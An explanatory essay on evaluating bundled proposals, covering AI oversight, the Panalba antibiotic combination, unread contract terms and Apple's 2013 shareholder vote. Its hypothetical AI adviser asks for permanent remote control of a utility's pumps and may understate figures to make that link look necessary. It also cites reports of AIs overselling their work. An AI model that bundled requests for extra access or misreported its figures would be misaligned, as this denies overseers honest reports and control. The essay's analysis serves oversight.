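# Evaluating AI proposals that bundle clear benefits with hard-to-verify risky parts

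## What a packaged proposal is and why it is hard to judge

A package is a proposal whose parts must be accepted or rejected together. A budget bill that also changes environmental law is a package, and so is a set of car features that a manufacturer sells only together. Many packages are harmless. A package becomes hard to judge when one part is plainly useful and another carries a risk that nobody can measure before the decision. A person who would have refused the risky part on its own then accepts it to get the rest.

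The *proposer* is whoever draws up the package, which may be an AI system, a company, a board or the leaders of a legislature. The *reviewer* is whoever must accept, reject or amend it. A part is *checkable* if the reviewer can establish its benefit or harm before deciding, with the time and resources available, and *hard to verify* if the reviewer cannot establish its risk within those limits.

The words "at an affordable cost" matter because most risks could be checked with enough years of testing. A part is hard to verify only for a particular reviewer with a particular budget and deadline. A national regulator with its own laboratory can check things that a town council cannot. People also engage more with checking AI output when it takes less effort or when the consequences of a mistake are clearer to them, according to experiments cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026),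 a long guide to running AI programming tools. The guide also warns that a software change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified, and this warning applies beyond software.

In AI oversight, a human reviewer must decide whether to use what an AI system has produced, often without being able to produce it unaided. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says a solution must stay reliable even when the reviewer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of people training a model to work out, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken.

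### Why proposers bundle

*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) lists three reasons groups settle many questions with one vote: some issues belong together, one vote saves time and trouble, and somebody may be manipulating the outcome. A reviewer should respond differently to each reason.

Splitting a package can destroy most of its value when the parts depend on each other. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a car buyer may want to pay for leather seats only if the car also has heated seats and a large screen. By contrast, the number of cup holders doesn't affect whether the same buyer wants advanced safety features, so the buyer can decide on each separately without losing anything.

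Bundling can also save the reviewer's time. Friends ordering a pizza can get their dinner sooner by voting once between a plain pizza and one with everything than by voting on each topping. Legislatures do the same with omnibus bills, which combine many measures into one. The Minnesota House describes these bills in an article as very efficient because a single vote replaces separate votes on all the bills inside. The saving is real but easy to overstate. Pat Garofalo, a Republican member, told a committee there that the centralisation needed to assemble such bills cancels out any efficiency they bring. But Jones and colleagues calculated that when issues are bundled at random and voters divide evenly on each one, the single vote still does the group slightly more good than harm on average.

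Packaged proposals are troublesome when the proposer wants a strong part to get a weak one accepted. *Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001) describes how this works with omnibus bills in the US Congress. The bill has a nucleus with wide support, and party leaders choose what to add to it, including measures too controversial to pass alone. Debate then centres on the nucleus, and members, who seldom know the details of the attachments, must accept or reject the whole bill. Asked about the contents of a 1998 spending bill, Senator Robert Byrd replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." Nearly all the omnibus bills that Krutz identified became law, while most ordinary bills fail, so a measure that could not pass alone benefits greatly from being attached to one. Krutz still judged omnibus bills good for legislatures on balance. The power to decide what goes to a vote and in what bundles is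 called agenda control, and *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that those who hold it gain by linking unrelated issues.

Reviewers can find it difficult to tell these reasons for bundling apart, because a proposer who wants to get something past them unnoticed will also say that the parts belong together or that one decision is quicker.

A risky part can also get into a proposal by mistake. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that researchers who do not read AI output closely are liable to build accidental flaws into their work. The AI system may have misunderstood what they wanted, or they may have left out necessary context without noticing. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and expect the volume of output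 to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does.

So a reviewer who looks only for signs of bad faith will miss much of the risk. Intent does affect how a proposer responds to questions. A proposer who included a risky part by accident will probably drop it when challenged, while one who included it deliberately is likely to have an answer ready.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a water utility asks an AI adviser to reduce its running costs, and the adviser returns one proposal with two parts. The first is a new pump schedule that saves £4.0m a year, which the utility can test in a trial before committing to it. The second is a permanent remote-control link that would let the adviser operate the pumps directly. The link saves a further £0.3m a year, but it may also cause a failure costing £100m, with an unknown yearly probability *p*.

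The utility can check the schedule by running it for a few months and reading the electricity bills. The link is hard to verify because a trial without an accident is very weak evidence about rare accidents. If *p* were 1%, a year-long trial would pass without incident 99 times out of 100. To be 95% confident from experience alone that *p* is below 0.3%, the utility would need about 1,000 years of operation without a failure, either from one link or from 1,000 similar links running for a year each.

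The utility can still work out how much risk it ought to tolerate. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, explains the standard calculation of an expected value: multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In millions of pounds a year, that gives

value of the package = 4.0 + 0.3 − 100*p* = 4.3 − 100*p*

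which reaches zero when *p* is 4.3%. This is the package's *break-even probability*, the chance of harm at which a part, or a package, stops being worth accepting. The link by itself is worth 0.3 − 100*p* and breaks even at 0.3%.

Bundling has therefore led the utility to tolerate about fourteen times as much annual risk from the same link. Because the link is permanent, that risk accumulates. The chance of at least one failure within twenty years is about 6% at 0.3% a year and about 58% at 4.3% a year, so a utility that accepted the package just short of its break-even point would more likely than not suffer the £100m failure in that time.

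The fourteenfold figure is the ratio of the savings, 4.3 divided by 0.3, so it does not depend on the size of the failure. A £200m failure would halve both break-even probabilities and leave their ratio unchanged. A reviewer can therefore calculate how far a package has loosened the standard for its riskiest part without estimating how bad the harm would be.

Bundling also weakens the reviewer's reason to investigate. Suppose the utility's engineers think that *p* lies somewhere between 0.05% and 2%. They can approve the whole package without learning anything more, since even at 2% it is worth £2.3m a year more than doing nothing. If the link were proposed alone, they would have to find out more or turn it down, because its break-even value of 0.3% falls inside their range.

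Governments use the same method when they cannot put a number on something important. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes the US budget office's instructions for a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, which calculates how large an unmeasured cost would have to be to reduce a rule's net benefit to zero. The British term is "switching value". HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through a made-up project with benefits of £3.54m, an initial investment of £2.0m and other costs of £0.958m. The project's net value would fall to zero if the investment rose to £2.582m, an overrun of 29%. The analyst then has to judge whether an overrun of that size is likely, which is usually easier than predicting the exact cost.

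Expected values treat a 1% chance of losing £100m as equal to a certain loss of £1m, but a utility that would go bankrupt if it lost £100m should treat the first as worse. HM Treasury warns that the usual ways of expressing uncertainty often fail to capture rare and extreme costs, and leaves it to decision makers to consider their appetite for risk. The sensible limit for a cautious utility is therefore somewhere below 0.3%.

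### When the parts depend on each other

The calculation so far assumes that the parts are *separable*, meaning that the value of each does not depend on whether the utility adopts the other. The World Bank's *Economic Analysis of Investment Operations*, a handbook for appraising development projects, calls for dropping any separable part with a negative value, even if the project as a whole has a positive value. If *p* is 1%, the link loses £0.7m a year, so the utility should drop it, however good the schedule is.

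Now suppose the schedule works properly only if someone can adjust the pumps from minute to minute, and without the link it saves just £1.0m. The whole package is still worth 4.3 − 100*p*. But the alternative is now a schedule worth £1.0m, so the link adds 3.3 − 100*p* and breaks even at 3.3%. Of that £3.3m, £0.3m is the link's own saving and £3.0m is the part of the schedule's saving that depends on the link.

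The table compares the options, in millions of pounds a year.

| Yearly chance of failure | Whole package | Schedule alone, if separable | Schedule alone, if it needs the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 0.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | −0.7 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

A reviewer who can only accept or reject the whole package accepts it in the first three rows. If the parts are separable, accepting is a mistake at a 1% risk and a serious one at 4%. If they are dependent, accepting is right at 1%, and at 4% it is a mistake that costs only £0.7m a year. Whether the utility should want the link at a 1% risk depends entirely on how much the schedule saves without the link.

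This is why a reviewer must know what each part is worth without the others. The value of the whole package is not enough, and neither is a list of savings for each part, because it leaves out how the parts affect each other. The World Bank's handbook gives an example of three components worth 100, 150 and 80 on their own. If they are separable, the three together are worth 330. In the dependent case, all three are worth 350 and the first two without the third are worth 260, so the third adds 90, more than its value of 80 in isolation. Parts can also reduce each other's value. A dam may supply electricity, irrigation and a lake for tourists, but generating as much power as possible could leave the lake empty when the tourists arrive.

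When components depend on each other, the World Bank tells analysts to appraise every combination. Three components make only seven combinations, but ten make 1,023, too many for a reviewer to appraise by hand. A proposer who knows the design can say which few matter, but then the reviewer is relying on the proposer again.

### Where the figures come from

In the water example, the decision depends on how much the schedule would save without the link. If that saving is £*s* million, the link's break-even probability of failure is (4.3 − *s*)%. Each time the adviser lowers its estimate of that saving by £1m, the tolerated risk of failure rises by one percentage point.

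Suppose the adviser reports that *s* is 1.0 when the truth is 4.0, and that *p* is 2%. On the adviser's figures, the link gains the utility £1.3m a year, but it actually loses £1.7m. The adviser need not have said anything false about the link's danger, which is what a careful reviewer would check.

A proposer's figures may well contain errors even without any plan to deceive. HM Treasury says people who appraise projects have a demonstrated tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, and tells them to correct for it using the errors in their past forecasts. AI systems have a similar fault. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that they oversell their work and play down or omit problems, mostly on tasks that are large or hard to check automatically. But marking down the claimed benefits will not catch the error in the water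 example, where the benefit given for the schedule alone is too low, and this makes the link look necessary.

A better remedy is for the utility to run the trial without the link, which measures *s* directly and tests the claim that the parts need each other. But a schedule that the adviser designed around remote control may do badly without it, even if a different schedule, designed for human operators, would save nearly as much. The World Bank's procedure allows for this by having analysts appraise each component using the most appropriate design for that component alone. The utility should therefore compare the package with the best schedule that doesn't use a link. If the only candidate to design that schedule is the adviser that proposed the link, the utility would do well to ask for a second opinion.

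Published security guidance suggests that utilities can often take advice from an AI system without giving it control. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries, covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment such as dams and wastewater plants. CISA encourages designs that push data out of the control network for an AI system to use, without giving that system persistent access to the network. It also advises operators to test AI systems away from live equipment first, to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to ask vendors whether a product can run without a continuous connection. An AI adviser could still produce a pump schedule under those conditions, and the trial would need to establish whether the schedule saves £4.0m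 or £1.0m.

### Ways to split a package

*Splitting* means dividing a package so that the reviewer assesses and decides each part separately. There are four main ways to do it:

- The reviewer can decide each part separately, as a legislature does when it divides a question and votes on the pieces in turn.
- The reviewer can strike a part out and keep the rest, which would cost the water utility £0.3m a year in savings if the parts are separable and £3.3m if they are not.
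- The reviewer can demand proof that each part contributes something of its own, so that the adviser would have to show what the link adds to the best schedule without one.
- The reviewer can adopt the checkable part first and leave the rest for later, which makes most sense when, as with a permanent link, the risky part would be hard to reverse.

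## Panalba: a useful antibiotic sold in one pill with a hazardous one

Since 1971 the United States has required each drug in a combined prescription pill to contribute something of its own. The rule followed a dispute over Panalba, an antibiotic capsule that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957.

Each capsule contained the antibiotics tetracycline, which works against a broad range of infections, and novobiocin, which works against fewer. Upjohn conceded that safer and more effective drugs already treated the infections novobiocin works against, according to Mintz's *FDA and Panalba* (1969), a *Science* article sharply critical of the company. Doctors could prescribe either drug alone, so the combination was easy to split.

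Upjohn said that 23,000 American doctors prescribed Panalba regularly and that they had prescribed more than 750 million doses. Panalba and the company's related combination drugs brought in over $30m a year, more than 12% of Upjohn's drug sales. These figures appear in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court ruling that decided the case.

### The evidence against novobiocin

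In 1962 Congress required drug manufacturers to support their claims of effectiveness with "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Drugs already on sale had two years before the requirement applied to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the National Academy of Sciences to review those older drugs. Five of the Academy's panels looked at products that combined antibiotics with each other or with sulfa drugs. They judged about 40 of these products ineffective and at least 50 dangerous, with Panalba in both groups. All 30 panel members agreed that such mixtures should come off the market.

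The panels called a mixture "ineffective" if it worked no better than its ingredients used separately. Panalba treated infections because it contained tetracycline, but nobody had shown that adding novobiocin made it work better.

The harms were easier to show. FDA commissioner Herbert Ley told a Senate subcommittee in May 1969 that about one in five patients who took Panalba's novobiocin could expect an allergic or similar reaction. Most who reacted would get an irritating rash. A smaller number suffered severe but temporary liver damage, and a few developed blood disorders. Blood disorders accounted for 11 of the 12 deaths among Panalba users that Upjohn had reported to the FDA. Bacteria also quickly became resistant to novobiocin, which could endanger people who had never taken it.

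Some of this evidence is weak. Mintz cites no trial for the one-in-five estimate, and a report of a death cannot by itself show which drug was responsible. The better evidence came from novobiocin given alone, which Upjohn sold as Albamycin. An Academy panel found frequent rashes and liver problems in patients taking it and voted 5 to 1 to withdraw the oral form. Upjohn agreed to a boxed warning about "the high frequency of adverse reactions".

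The FDA did not go as far as the panel. It required only the combinations to be taken off the market. Tetracycline and novobiocin could still be sold separately, the latter as a reserve drug for serious infections that less toxic drugs could not treat.

In March 1969 an FDA inspector found more evidence in Upjohn's own files. The company had sponsored controlled studies in 1960 and earlier but had never submitted them, although FDA regulations required it to. In one, a double-blind trial of 50 people with pneumonia, Bennett Billow found Panalba no more effective than tetracycline alone. A trial that small could have missed a useful benefit. If half had taken each drug and 80% of each group had recovered, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points. The pneumonia was also of a kind that tetracycline could treat, so novobiocin had little to add.

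The studies of blood levels were more damaging. E. L. Foltz found that Panalba produced lower blood levels of each drug than that drug produced alone. The capsule contained only half the usual dose of novobiocin, and in some patients none of it reached the blood. Max McQueen, the FDA medical officer who analysed the studies, concluded that Panalba contained enough novobiocin to do harm but too little to do good. Upjohn replied that "no valid conclusions could be drawn" from the studies.

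### Upjohn's fight to keep Panalba on sale

The FDA announced in December 1968 that it planned to withdraw Panalba. It gave Upjohn 30 days to submit evidence, then another 120. Upjohn and E. R. Squibb, which made another of the condemned mixtures, used the time to solicit almost 3,500 letters of support from doctors. Some doctors copied the companies' suggested wording, and the FDA received only ten letters supporting its position. Upjohn told the agency that it had no new controlled data and collecting some would take an elaborate, costly study lasting about two years.

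Upjohn's president and its lawyer also took the company's case to Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, at a meeting on 5 May 1969. Four days later Finch sent word that Upjohn must have a hearing, which would have kept Panalba on sale for months. He reversed that decision the same afternoon, after a congressional investigator asked to see the files. Finch's defenders said the company had misled him into believing that the FDA had broken a promise to hold a hearing.

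The FDA then revoked Panalba's certificates, and Upjohn sued. In July a federal judge in Kalamazoo held that the company had no automatic right to a hearing, but he blocked the ban until 30 days after the FDA had dealt with Upjohn's objections. The FDA rejected them in August and issued its final order in September. The agency agreed to delay enforcement while the appeals court considered the case, so Panalba was still on sale more than a year after the FDA said it intended to withdraw the drug.

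Some of Upjohn's complaints were reasonable. The FDA itself had certified these combinations as safe and effective since 1956 and had passed more than 2,400 batches. Until July 1969 the Academy kept its panel members' names secret to protect them from commercial pressure, so the company did not know who had judged its product and could not question them. The FDA also published its detailed description of what counted as a well-controlled trial on the same day as its final order.

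The Sixth Circuit answered that the requirement had been law since 1962 and that the FDA had asked for evidence in October 1966. That was more than two years before the December 1968 announcement, about as long as Upjohn said a proper study would take. But in 1966 the FDA asked for the best data available and did not tell the company to run new trials, so the court's answer addresses only part of the complaint.

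Upjohn's main argument was clinical experience. Thousands of doctors had watched their patients get better on Panalba for twelve years, which the company called "a very significant factor". Doctors also had a practical reason to like the capsule, since they may want to cover several bacteria at once when they don't yet know which one is causing an infection. The FDA accepted that laboratory tests on cultured bacteria suggested some advantage for the combination, but objected that nobody had connected those tests to results in patients. Many doctors thought the FDA was interfering with their right to prescribe by overruling them on the advice of anonymous experts.

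### Why 750 million doses could not settle the question

Twelve years of use would probably have exposed a pill that usually failed or often killed. But the dispute was over what novobiocin added to tetracycline, and for that the number of doses made no difference. The recoveries that doctors saw had three sources:

recoveries on Panalba = recoveries without treatment + extra from tetracycline + extra from adding novobiocin

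Suppose 90 of every 100 patients who take Panalba recover. Perhaps 60 would have recovered anyway, tetracycline cures another 30, and novobiocin adds nothing. Or perhaps 60 would have recovered anyway and the two drugs cure 15 each. Doctors would see the same 90 recoveries in both cases, so another 100 million doses would give them a more precise recovery rate but wouldn't show how many recoveries each drug caused.

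Side effects raise the same difficulty. A rash after a dose of Panalba could come from tetracycline, novobiocin or the illness. The Academy panel that reviewed mixtures of penicillin and sulfa drugs warned that when a patient takes several drugs, it is hard to tell which one caused a reaction. The worst harms were also too rare for a doctor to notice a pattern. Even if each of the 12 reported deaths had involved a different regular prescriber, only about one in 1,900 such doctors would have seen a death.

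Finding out what novobiocin added required comparing patients on Panalba with similar patients on tetracycline alone. One study that Upjohn relied on tried to make this kind of comparison in bronchitis patients, but with Albamycin-T, another Upjohn mixture of tetracycline and novobiocin. In the tetracycline group, 3 of 63 patients were having their first attack, compared with 9 of 60 in the combination group. First attacks probably clear up more easily, so the combination would have looked better even if novobiocin did nothing. The study's table also accounted for only 123 of its 143 patients.

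The appeals court upheld the ban. It ruled that neither commercial success nor wide acceptance by doctors was enough on its own to show that a drug worked, and it quoted the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who wrote that in medicine "there is no magical safety in numbers". It also found that none of Upjohn's 54 documents met the legal standard. The company therefore had no right to a full hearing, since cross-examining experts could not supply the controls that the studies lacked.

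A doctor who compared Panalba with giving no antibiotic would have been right to prefer Panalba. But compared with tetracycline alone, Panalba exposed patients to novobiocin's side effects for no proven benefit. If novobiocin added nothing, any chance of harm was enough to make tetracycline alone the better choice.

### The contribution test

The FDA's order of May 1969 objected that there was no substantial evidence "that each ingredient in the above combinations contributes to the claimed clinical effect". In 1971 the agency turned this objection into a general rule, now 21 CFR 300.50, *Fixed-combination prescription drugs for humans*. Under the rule, a company may combine two or more drugs in one pill when "each component makes a contribution to the claimed effects". The dose of each must also make the combination safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need the drugs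 together.

The first requirement is a *contribution test*, which requires the proposer to show that each part of the package adds something of its own. A doctor could not have afforded to find out what novobiocin added to Panalba, but a manufacturer earning $30m a year could pay for a trial. The rule makes the manufacturer bear that cost, and if the manufacturer has no evidence for a component, the FDA can refuse the combination without proving the component useless.

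Researchers usually measure each drug's contribution with a *factorial trial*, which tests the drugs separately and together. With two drugs, A and B, they can randomly assign patients to four groups: neither drug, A alone, B alone, or both. Here are invented results for 100 patients in each group.

| Treatment | Recovered | Developed a rash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 50 | 2 |
| A alone | 80 | 4 |
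| B alone | 60 | 20 |
| A and B together | 80 | 22 |

Adding B to A produces no extra recoveries and 18 extra rashes (the last row compared with A alone). Adding A to B produces 20 extra recoveries and 2 extra rashes (the last row compared with B alone). The combination fails because of B, so patients should take A by itself.

B works when patients take it alone, since 60 recover, compared with 50 when patients take neither drug. It adds nothing to A, perhaps because it cures patients whom A would have cured anyway. A company could therefore have good evidence that each drug works and still fail the test. Upjohn's director of product research admitted something similar in May 1969, when he told the FDA that the company had evidence that novobiocin worked but no evidence that the combinations did.

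Suppose that 95 patients had recovered on both drugs instead of 80. B would then add 15 recoveries and pass the contribution test. The FDA would still have to decide whether 15 recoveries were worth 18 rashes, which depends on how serious the infection is.

Chance affects these results too. With 100 patients in each group, the estimate that B adds no recoveries has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so B might add a few. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,400 patients per group.

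The FDA's version has only three groups, according to its proposal to revise the rule (Federal Register, 2015). It leaves out untreated patients because neither of the two comparisons uses them. Including them would show how many people recover without treatment and whether each drug works alone, but it would be wrong to leave a serious infection untreated just to find that out.

A pill with more ingredients needs more comparisons. For five drugs, the FDA would compare the full combination with each of the five versions that leave one drug out. The World Bank's method would cover 31 combinations. But if each of the FDA's comparisons has a 90% chance of detecting a real contribution, the chance of detecting all five is only about 59%. To raise that to 80%, each comparison would need a chance of nearly 96%, which would require more patients.

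Leaving out one drug at a time can also mislead when two drugs do the same job. If testers remove either one, the other makes up for it, so both appear useless, although removing both would make the pill worse. The sensible response is to drop one and test again.

### Combinations that work because they are combined

Some combination pills would be worse if a regulator split them. HIV can rapidly become resistant to a drug that a patient takes alone, so combining drugs helps each one keep working. A trial that gave some patients a single drug could leave them with a resistant virus, so the FDA accepts other evidence of each drug's contribution, such as earlier clinical studies of the combination and laboratory data. When a company puts two approved HIV drugs into one pill, it usually needs new clinical data only to show that the body absorbs them about as well from the pill as from separate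 doses.

Resistance is also a concern with tuberculosis. The FDA warns that resistant bacteria may develop when patients don't properly take tuberculosis drugs that are packaged together as separate products. Combining the drugs in a single pill keeps patients from taking one and skipping another, but then the doctor can't adjust one dose without changing the other, or stop a drug the patient no longer needs.

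Under a special provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may add an ingredient that doesn't treat the disease itself but makes the main drug safer, more effective or harder to abuse. For example, pyridoxine, a form of vitamin B6, reduces the toxicity of the tuberculosis drug isoniazid, and carbidopa lets patients with Parkinson's disease take less levodopa. The company must still show that the addition helps. For pyridoxine, the useful test compares isoniazid with and without it, since testing pyridoxine alone against tuberculosis would be pointless.

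Sometimes a factorial trial would be unethical because both drugs are already known to save lives. The Federal Register gives the example of combining a drug that prevents blood clots with one that lowers cholesterol. Patients who received only one drug would face a higher risk of a heart attack or death. Researchers may be able to avoid withholding treatment by using an older trial that randomly assigned patients to the cholesterol drug or a placebo, if many of them were already taking the anti-clotting drug. Among those patients, the difference in outcomes between the two groups shows what the cholesterol drug adds.

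Other combinations don't need a factorial trial. A cold remedy might contain one drug for fever, another for cough and a third for a blocked nose. If each drug works and none interferes with the others, the FDA can usually infer that each contributes. It would ask for more evidence if interference were a real possibility, for example if the cough medicine might weaken the decongestant.

### The rule in 2026

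The 2015 proposal would have extended section 300.50 to non-prescription drugs and to separate drugs sold in one package. The FDA already applied similar standards to both, so little would have changed in practice. The proposal would also have let the FDA waive the contribution test when compliance was infeasible, medically unreasonable or unethical. The FDA expected to grant waivers for many traditional medicines, which can contain too many ingredients to test one by one.

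A manufacturer could try to get such a waiver by adding unnecessary ingredients until testing became impractical. To prevent this, the FDA proposed that applicants also have to give a reasonable rationale for combining the ingredients.

The FDA reopened public comment on its proposed changes in April 2016 (*Fixed-Combination and Co-Packaged Drugs*, 2016), but the changes had not taken effect ten years later. A copy of the regulations last checked for updates on 6 August 2026 (CustomsMobile, *Fixed-combination prescription drugs for humans*) has only section 300.50 under "Combination Drugs", with its old title and none of the proposed new sections. The contribution test for prescription pills is therefore still the one the FDA adopted in 1971.

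The FDA is still working through the drugs it began reviewing in the 1960s. In May 2026 it announced that certain tablets combining estrogens with androgens were not proven effective, and gave companies without an approval until 26 June to stop shipping them across state lines, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Plug on 1970s Hormone Combo Tablets at Last* (2026).

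## Contracts: unread standard terms and Apple's four-part shareholder vote

The FDA reviews a combination pill before doctors can prescribe it, but most contracts get no such review before people sign them. If a consumer contract contains an unfair term, a court can remove it afterwards and keep the rest in force. Federal rules protect shareholders in American companies earlier, by requiring a company to separate its proposals before the vote, whether or not any of them is harmful.

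### Fine print that almost nobody opens

A business that sells to many people usually writes a single contract for all of them, known to lawyers as a standard-form contract. Someone buying software can see the price and what the program does. The terms on refunds, lawsuits and liability are in an accompanying licence, and the customer can't take the program without accepting it.

Licence terms are hard to verify only because checking them takes more effort than it seems worth. Anyone can read a licence, but a typical one takes eight to ten minutes, the customer can't negotiate any of it, and most of the terms matter only if something goes wrong.

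Some economists and judges have argued that most customers don't need to read standard terms. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde proposed in 1979 that a minority of careful readers can protect everyone else. A seller who offers bad terms loses the readers' business, and if it can't tell readers from other customers, it has to offer everyone good terms to keep the readers. This argument, called the informed-minority hypothesis, holds only if enough customers read the terms.

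Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, set out to count the people who read standard terms. They used records from American households that had agreed to install a program logging every web page they visited. In January 2007, 45,091 of these people visited the websites of 66 software companies, of which 56 sold software and 10 gave it away. All the companies posted their licences online, but none made customers agree to one during checkout.

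Visitors opened a licence in 55 of the 120,545 visits to the sellers' sites that covered at least two pages, or about one visit in 2,200. Many of those visitors were probably not shopping, so Bakos and colleagues also looked at people who had begun to pay. Of the 3,534 who did so during the month, 6 (0.17%) had opened the licence. Even those who opened one rarely read it through. Half of the readers on the sellers' sites left the licence page within 29 seconds.

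To find out whether so few readers could influence a seller, the researchers compared the sales at risk with the cost of better terms. Suppose a program sells for £100, and including a year's support would cost the seller £20 per customer. With 1,000 customers, leaving out the support saves £20,000. If two of them read the licence and refuse to buy, the seller loses £200. In general, the better term pays for itself only when

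share of customers who would refuse without it > cost of the term ÷ price

which in this example is 20%. Bakos and colleagues chose 20% as a reasonable estimate for support, after finding that software companies typically charged about a quarter of a product's price for a year of it. The readers they observed were about 200 times too few.

In 148,552 visits, the researchers found only three shoppers who had looked at information about licences elsewhere, on consumer or technology sites. Bakos and colleagues expanded the sample to 90 companies in the version published in 2014 and again found that one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence.

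These results are evidence against the idea that an informed minority protects other buyers, at least for software sold online. They don't show that the terms were bad. Marotta-Wurgler had earlier analysed 647 software licences and found that almost all favoured the seller more than the law's default rules do, though not all went as far as the law allowed. Sellers may have held back to protect their reputations.

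In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested what people will accept without noticing by asking 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network, NameDrop. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should take about half an hour to read. Readers of the terms of service spent 51 seconds on them, though they should take 16 minutes.

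On a consumer law blog, Sovern quoted a clause in the terms of service that assigned each user's first-born child to the network. Fortune (2016) reports that 98% of participants missed such "gotcha" clauses. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 or over. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that 83% of them agreed to terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or an eyeball.

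Most of the students didn't notice the clause, and would probably have missed an enforceable one in the same place. A participant who did notice it could have accepted it as a joke, since people in an experiment have little at stake and no court would enforce a claim on someone's child or kidney.

Making the terms easier to find doesn't seem to help much. Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were more one-sided. They may not have understood the terms, or may have wanted the software enough to accept them.

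### Removing a bad term afterwards

*Severance* means removing an unlawful or unfair term from a contract or law while the rest stays in force. Many contracts have a severability clause, under which the other terms still apply if a court finds one invalid. Businesses include these clauses mainly to protect the rest of the contract, but a customer who gets a term removed also benefits, because they keep the product at the original price without that term, a deal the business didn't offer at the time of sale.

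American courts can refuse to enforce a term they find unconscionable. As Bakos and colleagues explain, a customer usually has to show both that they had no real chance to understand or refuse the term and that it is extremely one-sided. In 2007, for example, a California appeals court struck down a term in a mobile phone contract that sent disputes to private arbitration and stopped customers from suing as a group. Some states also ban particular terms in advance. Idaho, Montana and North Carolina prohibit terms that fix where a consumer must sue.

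Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The rest of the contract still binds both sides if it can survive without that term, which it may not if its parts depend on each other.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such a contract in *Kásler* (2014). A Hungarian couple had a mortgage denominated in a foreign currency. The bank used one exchange rate to calculate how much they owed and a less favourable one for their repayments. If a court removed the term that set the repayment rate, nobody could calculate the instalments. The whole loan contract might then become invalid, and the couple could have had to repay everything at once. The court held that in this situation a national judge may replace the unfair term with a default rule from national law.

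### Why a drafter might include the term anyway

If the worst a court will do is strike out an unfair term, a business has little to lose by including one. Most customers will never challenge it, and some will obey it because they think they have to.

Suppose a company adds an unlawful £20 charge to contracts with 100,000 customers. If 1,000 of them go to court and get their money back, the company keeps £1.98m from the others. The charge would be unprofitable only if each successful challenge cost the company more than £1,980 on top of the refund.

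Courts can make an unfair term riskier for the business that wrote it by refusing to repair it. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a Spanish borrower took out a €30,000 car loan with an interest rate of about 8%, which rose to 29% on late payments. A Spanish court cut the late-payment rate to 19%, as national law allowed. The Court of Justice ruled that judges may not rewrite an unfair term, because businesses would then have less reason to leave such terms out. If judges could lower the rate, a lender who asked for too much would still get the highest rate a judge considered fair, but if they must delete the term, the lender risks losing the late-payment rate altogether.

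A court can also refuse to sever. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court found more than one unlawful term in an employer's arbitration agreement. It took this as a sign of a systematic effort to disadvantage employees and declined to enforce any of the agreement. The employer therefore lost a right to arbitrate that it could have had under lawful terms. In *Ramirez v. Charter Communications* (2024), the same court added that no fixed number of bad terms rules out severance, so a drafter can't be sure how many are safe.

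These rulings make losing a case more expensive, but they do little about customers who never sue. The EU directive also lets consumer organisations challenge terms in general use without waiting for an individual to sue. Since 2022, when national authorities act together against a widespread infringement, EU law has required the maximum fine to be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. A fine of that size could easily exceed the £1.98m in the example.

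Even a strict court has to decide that a term is unfair before removing it. That is harder when informed people disagree about which part of a package is bad, as Apple and one of its shareholders did in 2013.

### Apple's four changes and one vote

Ahead of its annual meeting in February 2013, Apple asked shareholders to approve changes to its articles of incorporation, the document that sets out how the company is governed. Proposal No. 2 combined four of them, which the federal judge Richard Sullivan described in his ruling (*Greenlight Capital, L.P. et al v. Apple, Inc*, 2013):

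- removing wording about directors' terms of office, so that directors would need a majority of votes to be elected;
- ending the board's power to issue preferred stock without asking shareholders;
- giving Apple's ordinary shares a nominal value of $0.00001 each, to avoid some state fees;
- removing obsolete provisions and making other changes to match.

Preferred stock gives its owners greater rights than ordinary shares do. Boards with "blank check" authority can create it whenever they like, and critics point out that a board could use this authority to block a takeover. Apple's plan to give up this authority was therefore usually seen as a concession to shareholders.

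The hedge fund Greenlight Capital, which owned 1.3 million Apple shares, disagreed. Its head, David Einhorn, wanted Apple to use the power to give shareholders a new kind of preferred stock that paid dividends. Apple had $137bn in cash at the time, according to IR Magazine, and Einhorn wanted shareholders to get more of it. Apple had rejected his preferred stock idea in September 2012.

Greenlight supported at least two of the other three changes. It asked Apple to withdraw the preferred stock change or hold a separate shareholder vote on it. When Apple refused, Greenlight sued, and an individual shareholder, Brian Gralnick, soon sued too.

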